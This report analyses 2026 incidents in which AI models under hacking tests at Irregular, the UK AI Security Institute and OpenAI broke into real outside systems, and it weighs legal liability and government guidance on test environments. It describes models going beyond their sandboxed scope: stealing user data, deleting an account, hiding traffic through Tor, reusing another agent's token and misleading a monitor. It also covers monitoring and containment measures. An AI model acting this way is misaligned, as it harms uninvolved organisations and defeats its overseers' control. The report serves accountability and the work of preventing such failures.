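| Who built the environment | Irregular, for developers that paid it | AISI, for its own research | OpenAI, partly with a vendor's software |
| Whether it intended internet access | No, by its own account | Yes | No |
| How models reached outsiders | An open connection | The connection AISI had provided | An unknown flaw in the package proxy |
| How the failure came to light | Anthropic searched old transcripts | AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic | Security teams at OpenAI and Hugging Face each noticed the activity |
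| Time before detection | About six months from the first known incident | Three days | Probably days; OpenAI's July post gives no exact interval |
| Response once detected | A fix in less than a day, according to Lahav | Containment within about an hour | Hugging Face had begun containing the attack before OpenAI made contact |
| Who answered for it publicly | Irregular, and each developer for its own model | AISI and a government minister | OpenAI |

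Irregular did worst of the three at detection, although it had the easiest task. Any traffic to a public address was a warning sign at Irregular, but AISI expected its models to use the internet, so it could not detect a problem from ordinary web traffic.

AISI was also somewhat lucky. Its general security monitoring raised the alarm because an agent had sent data through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. If the agent had used only ordinary connections, the alarm might not have gone off that morning. Staff then reviewed the agent's activity within minutes. AISI had an in-house security team and the authority to shut everything down at once. Both may be harder for a company of about 50 people to provide.

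CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks* dates OpenAI's incident at Irregular to 29 July, but OpenAI says that was the day Irregular reported the incident to OpenAI. Anthropic had warned Irregular on 27 July, so a break-in on 29 July would mean that Irregular had kept running connected tests after the warning. OpenAI's account does not support that.

AISI, the government tester, was slower to warn OpenAI than Irregular, the private contractor. AISI detected its incident on 28 July and told OpenAI on 3 August, the day before publishing. Irregular told OpenAI within two days of hearing from Anthropic. AISI may have needed the time to review all 122 runs, but OpenAI could have used those six days to check its own tests for similar behaviour.

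AISI handled disclosure better than Irregular. It published a full account a week after detection, including the number of runs and the models involved, whereas Irregular took 18 days and gave no total. AISI also notified GitHub before publishing and worked with it to notify the users the agents had contacted. This may be partly because AISI has no paying clients whose information it must keep confidential, and because publishing what it learns about models is part of its job.

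A government tester also answers to ministers, but that does not guarantee a critical review. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, told The Indian Express that the models "took deliberate, deceptive actions" and that AISI "caught it and stopped it quickly". In the quoted remarks, he did not mention that AISI had opened the connection or that nobody noticed for three days. AISI was more candid than Narayan about its own part and more careful about the models, saying that it could not yet be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

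AISI also depends on developers' goodwill, because they give it unreleased models voluntarily. The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* mentions reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers pending an American review. By October, AISI was testing new models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The article doesn't link the uncertainty over access to the July incident. Still, because AISI can lose its access, it has some of the same reasons as a contractor to stay on good terms with the companies it tests.

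The developers also kept some responsibility in AISI's case. They had agreed to let the institute test their models without classifiers, and OpenAI afterwards promised to review how it assesses requests to lower safeguards or enable internet access. Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately. If that is true, a developer could prevent a good deal of harm by supplying its monitoring along with its model. But one of Anthropic's monitors had missed nearly all of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident, though even a few flags might have been enough if someone had been reading them.

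### What three unlike cases cannot prove

The two cases show that a test can end in an attack on outsiders even when no private contractor is involved, so a ban on hiring contractors would not have prevented all of the 2026 incidents. They cannot show whether outsourcing makes such accidents more or less likely.

The best way to estimate the effect of outsourcing would be to compare tests that differed only in who ran them, but these three differed in almost everything. AISI opened the internet on purpose, Irregular left it open by mistake, and OpenAI blocked it. OpenAI was also testing a prototype more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, which may be why its models broke out of an environment that would have contained others. A contractor testing the same prototype with the same proxy might have had the same result.

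Mythos 5 comes closest to a fair comparison because both Irregular and AISI tested it. It attacked outsiders during testing at both organizations. At one, it had been falsely told that it had no internet access, and at the other, it had been given a connection to use. This makes it more likely that some of the risk came from the model and would have been present with any tester. The comparison does not help rank the testers, because their tasks and prompts also differed.

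The cases also don't provide usable failure rates, because nobody has published how many comparable tests contractors, governments and developers ran in 2026, with which models and which network settings. One contractor's failures could be the only ones that occurred among many contractors, or only the ones that have been found. A tester that searches its transcripts and publishes the results will look worse than one that does neither. OpenAI said in July that its models had used exposed credentials to get into a few outside accounts during other evaluations, so the Hugging Face break-in was not its only in-house case.

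More cases have appeared since. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) describes three events in October in which agents probed the research organisation's site and impersonated staff, but did not reach private data. The events happened during an outside evaluation of alignment, rather than hacking, that involved Trajectory Labs, a public-benefit corporation. Adding this case would tip a simple count of incidents towards outside testers, but such a count is a poor guide to the underlying risk because it includes only the incidents that organisations happen to disclose.

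The three testers were not entirely separate. AISI and Irregular had published joint research on cyber evaluations earlier in the year, and AISI describes open internet access and disabled classifiers as common practice in the field. All three removed the safeguards from capable models and gave them hacking tasks. If that shared practice caused most of the failures, comparing the organisations would reveal little about its effect, because none of them kept the safeguards on.

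## Who is legally responsible for harm caused during an outsourced test

None of the organisations that models attacked during Irregular's tests appears to have sued, and a court would have little precedent if one did. Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question, according to *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026).

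Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded users' email addresses, read chat histories and deleted an account on a website whose domain matched Irregular's fictional company. The server also stopped responding. Suppose the website's owner paid to investigate the intrusion, restore the account and warn users, lost some business while the site was down, and now wants compensation. The owner could sue Anthropic, Irregular or both.

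The rules below come from US federal law and the law of California, where Anthropic is based. Some of them differ in other states. Irregular is a Tel Aviv company, so the owner would first have to persuade a California court that it has jurisdiction over the firm. Irregular's work for California clients would help the owner's argument.

### Anti-hacking law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. A victim can also sue, but must usually show at least $5,000 of loss within a year. The cost of investigating the intrusion counts towards that sum, so the computer's owner would probably reach it.

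The violation is harder to prove because neither company meant to enter the owner's site. The closest precedent is *United States v. Morris* (1991), about Robert Morris, a graduate student whose self-copying program had disabled computers across the early internet. Morris said he had not intended any damage, but the appeals court upheld his conviction because the law required only that he had intended the unauthorised access. A developer therefore can't avoid liability by saying that its program did more harm than planned. But Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers, whereas Anthropic and Irregular meant the model to enter a simulated machine set up for the purpose.

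The model's state of mind probably cannot fill this gap. An employer is usually liable for what its employees do in the course of their work, even when they disobey orders. But the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as agents. In Anthropic's reruns, Opus 4.7 usually said that the company was real. If a human tester had said this, it would be damning evidence against them, but a court following the Restatement would ask what people at the two companies knew.

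Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, describes the result as "victims without perpetrators" in a New York Times article carried by The Indian Express. The same article quotes an Australian official who wants to trace liability to the intent of whoever created or directed the agent. The website owner would probably get nothing under that standard. The CFAA also rules out suits over negligently designed software, so the owner could not use it to sue Anthropic for training the model badly.

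California's equivalent, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, is somewhat broader. It sets no minimum loss, and it covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes someone or something else to access it. The owner could argue that both companies knew they were causing a model to break into computers and had no permission to access the owner's. The companies would answer that they knew only about the simulated target.

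Since January 2026, another California law, Civil Code section 1714.46, has prevented a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Anthropic developed the model and Irregular used it, so the section probably covers both. Each could still present evidence on causation, foreseeability and other people's fault, including the other company's. The owner would still have to prove knowledge under the anti-hacking law.

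Both companies say they did not know about the open connection until late July. A legal claim would be much stronger against a company that had run a test after learning the machines were online.

### Negligence

Negligence is the owner's best claim because it doesn't require intent. The owner would have to show that a company owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, causing a loss that the law compensates.

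California law makes people responsible by default for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care, including injuries to strangers, but it makes a large exception for purely economic loss. After a 2015 gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from their homes, local businesses sued the gas company over lost income. The state's Supreme Court held in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019) that the company owed them no duty to prevent such losses, because the leak had not injured them or damaged their property.

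Most of the website owner's losses are economic too. The owner could argue that the deleted account and the unresponsive server are damage to property, although it is unsettled whether lost data counts. It could also argue that the court in the gas case was worried about liability to an unlimited number of businesses, whereas here a model broke into one company's own system. These are decent arguments, but the claim could easily fail at this point, before the court considers whether anyone was careless.

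If a duty exists, the open connection is the clearest breach. Courts still use the test Judge Learned Hand proposed in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of the accident without it and L is the size of the loss.

Anthropic's July review found incidents in six of 141,006 runs. If each of the six cost an outsider $50,000, an illustrative figure, the expected loss would be about $2 a run, or $10,600 for a job of 5,000 runs. Trying to load a public web page from a test machine takes about a minute, so Irregular would struggle to explain why nobody did it. Anthropic could have asked for the check, though a court might accept that it had reason to trust a specialist.

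Anthropic left out the statement of scope, though adding a sentence to the prompt would have cost almost nothing. Responsibility for monitoring is less clear-cut. Paying a person to read 5,000 very long transcripts would have cost far more than $10,600, so a court might excuse both companies for not doing it. It would be less likely to excuse them for not setting up an alarm for traffic to public addresses, because an alarm would have been cheap.

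The companies might reply that others in the field tested in much the same way. Hand's court rejected a similar defence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugboats had lost their barges in a storm that their crews could have avoided with working radios. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the court held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

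Foreseeability is also open to argument. Calo thinks negligence may be difficult to prove when a model behaves harmfully for the first time. But the model's task was to break in, and Anthropic had switched off the classifiers that would have stopped it, so it was fairly easy to foresee that such a model might attack a real system if it could reach one. Monroy writes in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may treat even unexpected AI conduct as foreseeable evidence of poor safeguards.

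Anthropic has published some of the best evidence on causation. It accepts that its models' break-ins would not have happened on isolated machines, which points to Irregular's network as a cause. Its reruns suggest that its own prompt was also a cause, because an explicit prohibition stopped Opus 4.7 from acting against the real company every time. A defence lawyer would argue that the instruction might have lost its effect over such a long run.

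The owner could not use Anthropic's new requirement for scope statements to prove negligence, because California generally excludes later repairs as evidence of it. It is less clear whether a court would treat the reruns as part of the repair or as evidence of what had happened.

Models from several developers probably attacked this website, so the owner might also be unable to prove whose model took its data. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired carelessly in the plaintiff's direction, and he could not tell which of them had hit him. California's Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that he was not to blame. The owner could ask a court to place the same burden on the developers, though the court may see no need if the model can be identified from Irregular's logs. The owner would not have to prove whose model it was in a claim against Irregular, because Irregular ran all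 the tests.

The owner would depend on such logs in any case. Lowenstein Sandler, a US law firm, points out that the party that caused each incident also held the main record of it. The owner can use logs to prove what happened only if the other company has kept them and has to hand them over.

Both defendants would probably also mention the site's weak security. California reduces an award by the victim's share of the fault but does not cancel it.

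### Product liability

The owner would not have to prove carelessness in a product liability claim. Companies that sell or distribute a defective product can be strictly liable for the injuries it causes, and in California even a bystander can sue. The owner could argue that Opus 4.7 was defective because it attacked a company it had identified as real.

This theory fits a model on sale better than a model under test. Anthropic had supplied Opus 4.7 to a contractor for evaluation, without the safeguards its customers get, and may not have put anything on the market in the relevant sense. Irregular was selling a service. Courts traditionally apply strict liability to products and negligence to services, and software has never been clearly one or the other.

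That may be changing. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes lawsuits in which families pleaded both strict product liability and negligence over harmful chatbot conversations. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a 14-year-old's suicide, a federal judge in Florida let product claims go forward. George Mason University (2026) uses the case to explain the divide between products and services. But the chatbot in that case had been released to the public, and the victim had died. Strict liability generally covers injury and property damage, so the website owner would still have to show harm beyond financial loss.

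### When a client answers for its contractor

The owner may want Anthropic to pay for Irregular's mistakes as well as Anthropic's own, particularly if Irregular cannot pay. Under US law, a client is generally not liable for the negligence of an independent contractor, meaning one that controls how it does its work. The contractor is usually better able to prevent accidents, insure against them and include the cost in its price. Irregular seems to be an independent contractor, because it designed and ran the environments itself.

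The New York Times article does not mention this rule. Experts in the article say that a developer could be liable if its agent hacks a company during a test, and that there is little doubt about who is responsible even if the developer used an outside testing firm. Such a firm differs from a careless customer, but the developer would certainly argue that its contractor's negligence was not its own.

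The rule has never protected a client from its own negligence, so Anthropic would still be responsible for the prompt. The rule also has many exceptions, and a Minnesota court said in 1937 that it served mainly as an introduction to them. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's summary of the law on civil wrongs, lists the exceptions. Four of them might make Anthropic liable for an open connection that was Irregular's responsibility.

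**Careless selection.** A client is liable if it fails to take reasonable care to hire a competent contractor and the contractor's incompetence causes the harm. Such a claim against Anthropic looks weak on the known facts, because Irregular was one of a handful of firms able to do the work, several leading developers used it, and no earlier failure of this kind was public. The claim would be stronger if Anthropic hired Irregular again without checking that it had fixed the problems and the same thing happened.

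**Retained control.** A client that keeps control over part of the work must exercise that control with reasonable care. Anthropic kept control of the prompt, the harness and the model's safeguards, and both companies could monitor the runs. This exception is probably the owner's best way to hold Anthropic liable, though it overlaps with the claim for Anthropic's own negligence and does not obviously extend to the network.

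California's Supreme Court considered retained control in *Hooker v. Department of Transportation* (2002). A crane had tipped over and killed its operator after he pulled in its stabilisers to let traffic past. The state agency that had hired his employer could have stopped the traffic but had not. The court held that the agency was not liable for only permitting an unsafe practice, because its use of control had to contribute actively to the injury. That strict test applies to a contractor's own workers, who normally have workers' compensation, and outsiders may face an easier test. Anthropic's prompt might meet even the strict test, because it actively gave the model false information about the network.

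**Unusually dangerous work.** A client may be liable if the work carries a special risk that calls for special precautions and the contractor fails to take them. In *Loe v. Lenhardt* (1961), Oregon's Supreme Court held a farmer responsible when the pilot he had hired to spray his land let chemicals drift onto a neighbour's crops. The case is a fairly good analogy for the outsourced test, because a model with hacking tools and no classifiers is useful inside the test boundary but harmful outside it, and both companies knew that the boundary mattered. Irregular's mistake was also in the precaution that this danger required. Courts are more reluctant to hold a client liable for carelessness unrelated to the special risk, such as when a contractor's employee causes a car accident on the way to work.

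A related doctrine imposes liability for abnormally dangerous activities even when everyone has been careful. It would be harder to use here, because courts ask whether reasonable care could have removed the danger. Irregular's chief executive says the fix took less than a day, which suggests reasonable care would have been enough.

**Duties that cannot be delegated.** A client can hire a contractor to perform certain duties but remains liable if the contractor performs them badly. In *Maloney v. Rath* (1968), a driver's brakes failed because a mechanic had repaired them negligently, which she had no reason to suspect. California's Supreme Court still held her liable because she could not delegate her duty to maintain safe brakes. The court relied on the state's vehicle code and on how dangerous a car without brakes is.

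Anthropic, too, had relied on a specialist and did not know about the fault. But no court has yet held that a developer has a non-delegable duty to contain a model under test, and the owner would need a statute or a strong public policy reason to establish one. Anthropic's promise to make repairs as if it alone were responsible would not by itself create such a duty.

The Restatement limits all four exceptions to physical harm, which includes property damage but not purely financial loss. The owner would again face the question of whether a deleted account and an unresponsive server count as physical harm.

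### Indemnities

Contracts between companies often include an indemnity, which is a promise by one party to cover another's losses, and a cap on how much either side can owe. Irregular's contracts with its clients are not public, so outsiders do not know whether they include indemnities or which party they would protect.

Suppose a court awarded the website owner $100,000 against both companies. California lets a plaintiff collect all of an economic loss from any defendant responsible for it, and the owner might choose Anthropic because it is richer. If Irregular had promised to indemnify Anthropic up to $40,000, Anthropic could recover that amount and would bear the other $60,000. If Anthropic had instead promised to indemnify Irregular in full, Anthropic would bear the full $100,000.

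The owner would receive $100,000 in each case. It signed neither contract, so the companies' agreement about who ultimately pays cannot remove its claim. But an indemnity from Irregular protects Anthropic only if Irregular can pay, so Anthropic might have to bear the whole award if Irregular became insolvent.

Without an indemnity, the companies could ask a court to divide the cost according to fault, a procedure that California's Supreme Court approved in *American Motorcycle Association v. Superior Court* (1978). If the court found Irregular 70% at fault and Anthropic 30%, Anthropic could pay the owner the full $100,000 and then claim $70,000 from Irregular.

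Indemnities also affect how careful each company is. A court could find both companies liable, but their contract could leave one of them with nothing to pay. A developer fully indemnified by a solvent contractor has less financial reason to check the contractor's network, and a contractor fully indemnified by the developer has less financial reason to maintain it.

### Lawsuits, inquiries and proposed laws

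No court had ruled on liability for any of the 2026 test incidents by mid-November, when the most recent reports appeared. The main lawsuits concern OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, which came from a test OpenAI ran itself. None of the reported legal actions clearly focuses on a contractor-run test, though two could extend to such a test.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit that had not itself been hacked, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, decided that somebody should sue after Hugging Face indicated it would not, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026).

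LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking California's anti-hacking law, but it sued under the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful business practices and requires LASST to show an injury of its own. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports LASST's claim that its staff diverted "dozens of hours of work" to briefing regulators and the public about the attack. This claim of injury has some support, because California's Supreme Court accepted diverted staff time as an injury in a 2023 case that a doctors' association brought against the insurer Aetna.

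OpenAI calls LASST's suit "completely without merit". LASST wants an order forbidding OpenAI and its agents from accessing computers without authorisation, and does not seek damages (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). Private plaintiffs cannot get damages under the Unfair Competition Law, so the website owner would have to sue under a different law to recover them. A ruling on what counts as "knowingly" causing access would still matter to the owner.

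According to California Political Review, Whitmer told Politico that the same law applies to other AI companies' incidents. He may be right that it could, but the facts of the Hugging Face incident are better for a plaintiff than those of the Irregular incident. First, LASST argues in its complaint that OpenAI is responsible as "both the developer and deployer" of the AI, and a contractor-run test divides those roles. Second, LASST says that OpenAI took the compromised package proxy offline on 5 July and resumed its evaluations two days later. OpenAI therefore arguably had a warning before the attack, which neither Anthropic nor Irregular is known to have had.

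A broader suit followed on 12 November. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which three other non-profits joined, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX as defendants. They include all four developers whose models broke into real systems during tests at Irregular. The complaint opens with other events, such as the Hugging Face attack and a false report that an AI agent sent to the Philadelphia police. It is still the suit most likely to cover Irregular's tests, although Irregular is not a defendant.

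California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November for unfair competition and public nuisance, which is a harm to a community or a large number of people. He says in his complaint that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes these as cases OpenAI reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. Press accounts don't specify whether they include OpenAI's break-in at Irregular.

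Bonta asks for penalties of $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, a small sum for OpenAI. A court could count violations differently, but the requests for an injunction and the surrender of profits matter more. The complaint leaves room for 100 unnamed defendants, so Bonta could in principle add a contractor. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

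Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Detrow and Myrow (2026) in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* that the case could lead a judge to order better monitoring, and that the exchange of evidence before trial could produce a fuller account of what happened. In a case about Irregular, that exchange might reveal the contracts and explain the misunderstanding about internet access, unless the parties settled first.

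Other states have gone less far. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that in August, Iowa's attorney general led 15 states in directing OpenAI to preserve its Hugging Face records. Florida had sued OpenAI in June over the dangers of ChatGPT, before the hacking came to light. On 28 September, it cited the hacks when it asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without third-party-approved guardrails, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*. At least eight other states have sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users rather than the hacks.

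The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating the industry. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic each a demand of more than 50 pages for documents on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. It demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October and had taken no formal action by 4 November, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). These demands for documents could well cover the tests at Irregular. The inquiry also includes METR, which investigated incidents for the developers.

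FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told Reuters that the logs showed AI systems following instructions rather than acting on their own. If courts agreed, the lack of human intent would matter less, because a person wrote the instructions. At Irregular, though, the instructions were to attack a fictional company.

Congress could settle some of this. Several senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. "Users" would presumably include a contractor that runs a model in a test. At a hearing on 30 September, Senator Josh Hawley said lawmakers might need to clarify that AI agents should be liable like people and companies, but did not have to invent an entirely new system. These are only proposals, so a court hearing the website owner's case would have to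 apply existing law.

### Where liability should fall

The case for making the developer liable is that the developer trained the model, chose to remove the safeguards and can usually afford to pay. It is also the only party that can make the model less likely to attack someone uninvolved in the test. If hiring a contractor removed the developer's liability, developers could send their riskiest tests to small companies that could never pay for a serious accident. Such a company also has too little reason to prevent an accident, since it cannot lose more than it owns.

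But a developer cannot easily inspect every setting on a contractor's network. If it had to pay for whatever the contractor did wrong, it might bring more tests in-house, which would not necessarily make them safer, as OpenAI's escape shows. It would also lose some of the independent scrutiny it hired the contractor to provide.

Irregular could have prevented the break-ins most cheaply, which is the main argument for holding the contractor liable. One check on its machines would have protected all its testing clients and everyone their models might attack. But a large judgment could close a company as small as Irregular. Insurers might charge so much that other small testers would leave the market, and there are already few of them. Holding only the contractor liable would also give Anthropic no financial reason to write a better prompt or train a more cautious model.

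Holding both companies liable seems to fit what happened best, since either could probably have prevented the attack on the website. If the website's owner could collect its full loss from either company, each would have a reason to check the other's work, and the owner would not have to work out how they had divided the job. The drawbacks are that the companies might spend years arguing over their shares and that Anthropic would often end up paying Irregular's share. But Anthropic chose Irregular and could have negotiated an indemnity or required insurance, whereas the owner had no say.

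California already allows this kind of joint liability for economic loss, so the owner's main problem is showing that either company owed it a duty. A legislature could solve that narrowly by letting affected organisations recover the cost of investigating an intrusion and repairing the damage, without having to prove that anyone intended it.

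## Government guidance, laws and contract terms for outside testing

An affected organisation can claim compensation only after a model has attacked it. Governments, lawyers and security specialists have also proposed rules that apply before and during a test, some in response to the 2026 break-ins. A practical way to judge each rule is to ask whether a company following it would have found the open connection on Irregular's machines before a model used it.

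### Ten voluntary practices from US agencies

On 16 October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published guidance on securing AI test environments. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) calls it the federal government's most detailed guidance on the subject. The agencies write "super intelligence" or "SI" where most people would write "AI", because a recent executive order requires the term in official documents.

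NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is voluntary. The agencies wrote it mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, so it applies to a contractor such as Irregular as much as to the developer that hires it. Developers send Irregular unreleased agents with reduced safeguards, and according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, CISA was thinking particularly of such agents.

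The agencies' most useful advice for preventing a repeat is to restrict network access. Where possible, they want an agent to reach only the sites on a strict list, with any necessary traffic routed through a monitored gateway. They also advise organisations to test these controls before relying on them, and to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities".

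A tester that did all this would very likely have found Irregular's open connection. A test of the controls would have shown that the machines could load a public web page. If nobody had run that test, a gateway would have blocked or recorded the model's traffic. But Irregular already intended its machines to be isolated, and a strict list that existed only in a plan would have failed in the same way, so the protection comes from testing the actual machine. The agencies do not specify who should do that when one company owns the network and another owns the model. That arrangement let both Anthropic and Irregular miss the fault.

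The agencies also want the agent's instructions to state the scope of its task and any restrictions. Anthropic's prompts did not include this, but adding it would not have revealed the open connection.

Much of the rest of the guidance is about monitoring. A summary by lawyers at Epstein Becker Green in National Law Review lists the model, its harness, the host machine and the network as things to monitor. The agencies also suggest planting "canaries", which are decoys that raise an alarm if an agent leaves its boundaries. They warn that a model's output may contain material that manipulates the monitor reading it. In the PyPI incident, Mythos 5's reasoning misled one of Anthropic's monitors, perhaps unintentionally.

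The agencies caution against relying only on AI systems to restrain other AI systems. Following this advice would be a large change for developers. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that developers had come to rely almost entirely on AI to monitor tests, because there is too much data for people to read.

The advice on evidence is that people should verify the key facts after an incident and that models from a different family should cross-check the analysis. Anthropic's searches with Claude and METR's use of GPT-5.6 Sol at OpenAI did not meet the second condition. Meeting it would have required showing confidential transcripts to another company's model, which a developer may not want to do.

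### What the practices ask of outsiders and managers

The agencies recommend that organisations have independent external auditors and evaluators assess their controls, monitoring and incident detection. These auditors would check whether the place where a model runs is safe, whereas developers asked Irregular to measure what the model could do. Since the practices also apply to contractors, Irregular should have had its own auditor.

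Critics cited by CyberScoop think that Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a small group of little-known organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the companies do not use established cybersecurity firms. The reason may be that few of those firms know how to measure an AI model's dangerous abilities. But many firms can check whether a machine is connected to the internet, so a shortage of specialist AI testers does not explain why nobody independent checked Irregular's network.

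Senior managers should allow an evaluation to start, or to resume after an incident, only if they find the risk acceptable. The agencies let one written risk assessment cover many runs, so this is feasible for a job of several thousand runs. Such an assessment would have helped little at Irregular unless somebody had tested the network first, because managers at both companies would have approved the evaluations believing the machines were offline.

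After an incident, the organisation should notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised, including those that were not its final target. It should share timelines and transcripts with the people handling the incident at each affected organisation, and share lessons with other developers and testing firms. It should first make any reports the law requires, then voluntarily send NIST and the NSA details of what the agent did and why. Where appropriate, it should also tell the public as early as is feasible.

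The agencies also ask for voluntary reports of near misses, which are events that caused no incident but carried a foreseeable risk of one. An open connection on a machine that runs hacking tests would probably qualify even if no model had used it. If a tester had reported such a connection in 2025, other testers might have checked their machines before January.

It is slightly unclear whether Irregular's break-ins meet the agencies' definition of an incident, in which an agent must take significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the limits on its task or human oversight of it. The limits can be implicit, so a break-in could qualify even if the prompt omitted the scope, and the agencies give exploiting a misconfiguration caused by human error as an example. However, several models were instructed to attack a company with a particular name and attacked a real company with that name.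 FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson's view is that AI systems in the 2026 incidents were following instructions, which would put some of these cases outside the definition if applied here. The agencies' wording better fits the view that the break-ins were uninstructed, since no operator directed a model to attack a real business.

The practices are voluntary but may still acquire some force. The Epstein Becker Green lawyers expect them to become a benchmark for whether a company behaved reasonably, which is the central question in a negligence claim. They also expect the new definitions to appear in contracts and insurance questionnaires. After October 2026, a contractor that ignored the advice on testing its network would be in a weaker position than Irregular was in July.

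### The missing advice for affected organisations

In December, an executive at the security company Mitiga objected in TechRadar (*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*) that the agencies had written for AI companies and neglected the organisations those companies' agents attack. By his count, four developers disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised action by agents between July and October, and about half reached an outside party. None of those parties was training or evaluating an agent at the time, so none belonged to the document's main audience.

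In addition to the duty to notify these organisations, the agencies recommend that testers set up a channel through which affected parties can report an incident. Such a channel is useful only to an organisation that has noticed an intrusion and knows whom to contact. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had noticed anything. If one had, it would have found an intruder in its logs but perhaps nothing to connect the intruder with a testing firm in Tel Aviv.

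Interim advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre would help with the second problem. Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* reports that the centre wants anyone whose agent communicates with other people's systems to make the agent's origin as easy to identify as possible. A tester could do this by routing the agent's traffic through addresses registered in the tester's name, with a contact for complaints. This would not work if the agent hid its traffic, as one did with Tor in the UK AI Security Institute's test, but most of the known intrusions did not involve hiding traffic.

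The objection is strongest on record-keeping. Companies typically keep security logs for 90 days, according to the Mitiga executive. OpenAI notified Australia of a breach 84 days after it happened, and Google took about four months to confirm its break-ins publicly. One organisation was affected in January, and Anthropic could not have told it until August. By then, an organisation with ordinary log retention would have lost its own evidence and had to accept the account of the companies that caused the intrusion.

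He recommends that businesses keep logs longer and put notification terms in their contracts with suppliers of AI agents. Mitiga, a security vendor, may benefit if companies take this advice. Longer retention would help anyone who can afford it. Notification terms protect a company only from agents it has bought, so they would not have helped the owner of the domain that matched Irregular's fictional company, who had no contract with anyone involved and no reason to seek one.

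He also criticises the list of things to monitor because it leaves out identity, meaning the accounts, tokens and permissions an agent uses to act on other systems. The omission matters for tests that deliberately give agents internet access. When GPT-5.6 Sol reused another agent's GitHub token in the British test, the most direct evidence would have been a record of which agent had logged in with which token.

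NIST may fill part of the gap. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to revise its general incident-response guide, which ordinary organisations use, and is considering a new part on AI systems that cause harm through misuse, malfunction or unintended action. This guidance would help an affected organisation respond, but someone would still have to tell the organisation about an intrusion it had missed.

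### Australia's guidance on test environments

The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, published *Securing AI testing environments* on 12 November 2026. It is also voluntary, and it relates more closely to Irregular's work than the American document does. It covers tests of cyber capability in which a model has access to tools, credentials or a network, or runs with its safeguards reduced or disabled. It does not cover AI systems in ordinary use.

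The directorate recommends threat modelling, which means working out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access. It also recommends short-lived credentials that the tester can quickly revoke, emergency shutdown rehearsals, and using past incidents to improve later tests.

This advice might have caught Irregular's defect, depending on how the tester carried it out. A tester who based the threat model on the design documents would have assumed that the agent had no internet access, and might never have considered a real website as a target. A better threat model would have included the possibility that the isolation had failed, and somebody would then have checked. Short-lived credentials would have made little difference, because the models used credentials that belonged to the affected organisations.

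The advice on shutdowns is more relevant to the January incident, in which Anthropic's command for ending a run failed. The model was meant to use that command, so rehearsing only the operators' own controls could have missed the fault. A tester would need to rehearse the model's command as well.

The directorate warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards to control the risk. Anthropic's reruns support the warning, because reminders about scope soon lost much of their effect on Mythos 5. The American recommendation to state the scope is still sound, but testers should use it only to supplement a closed network.

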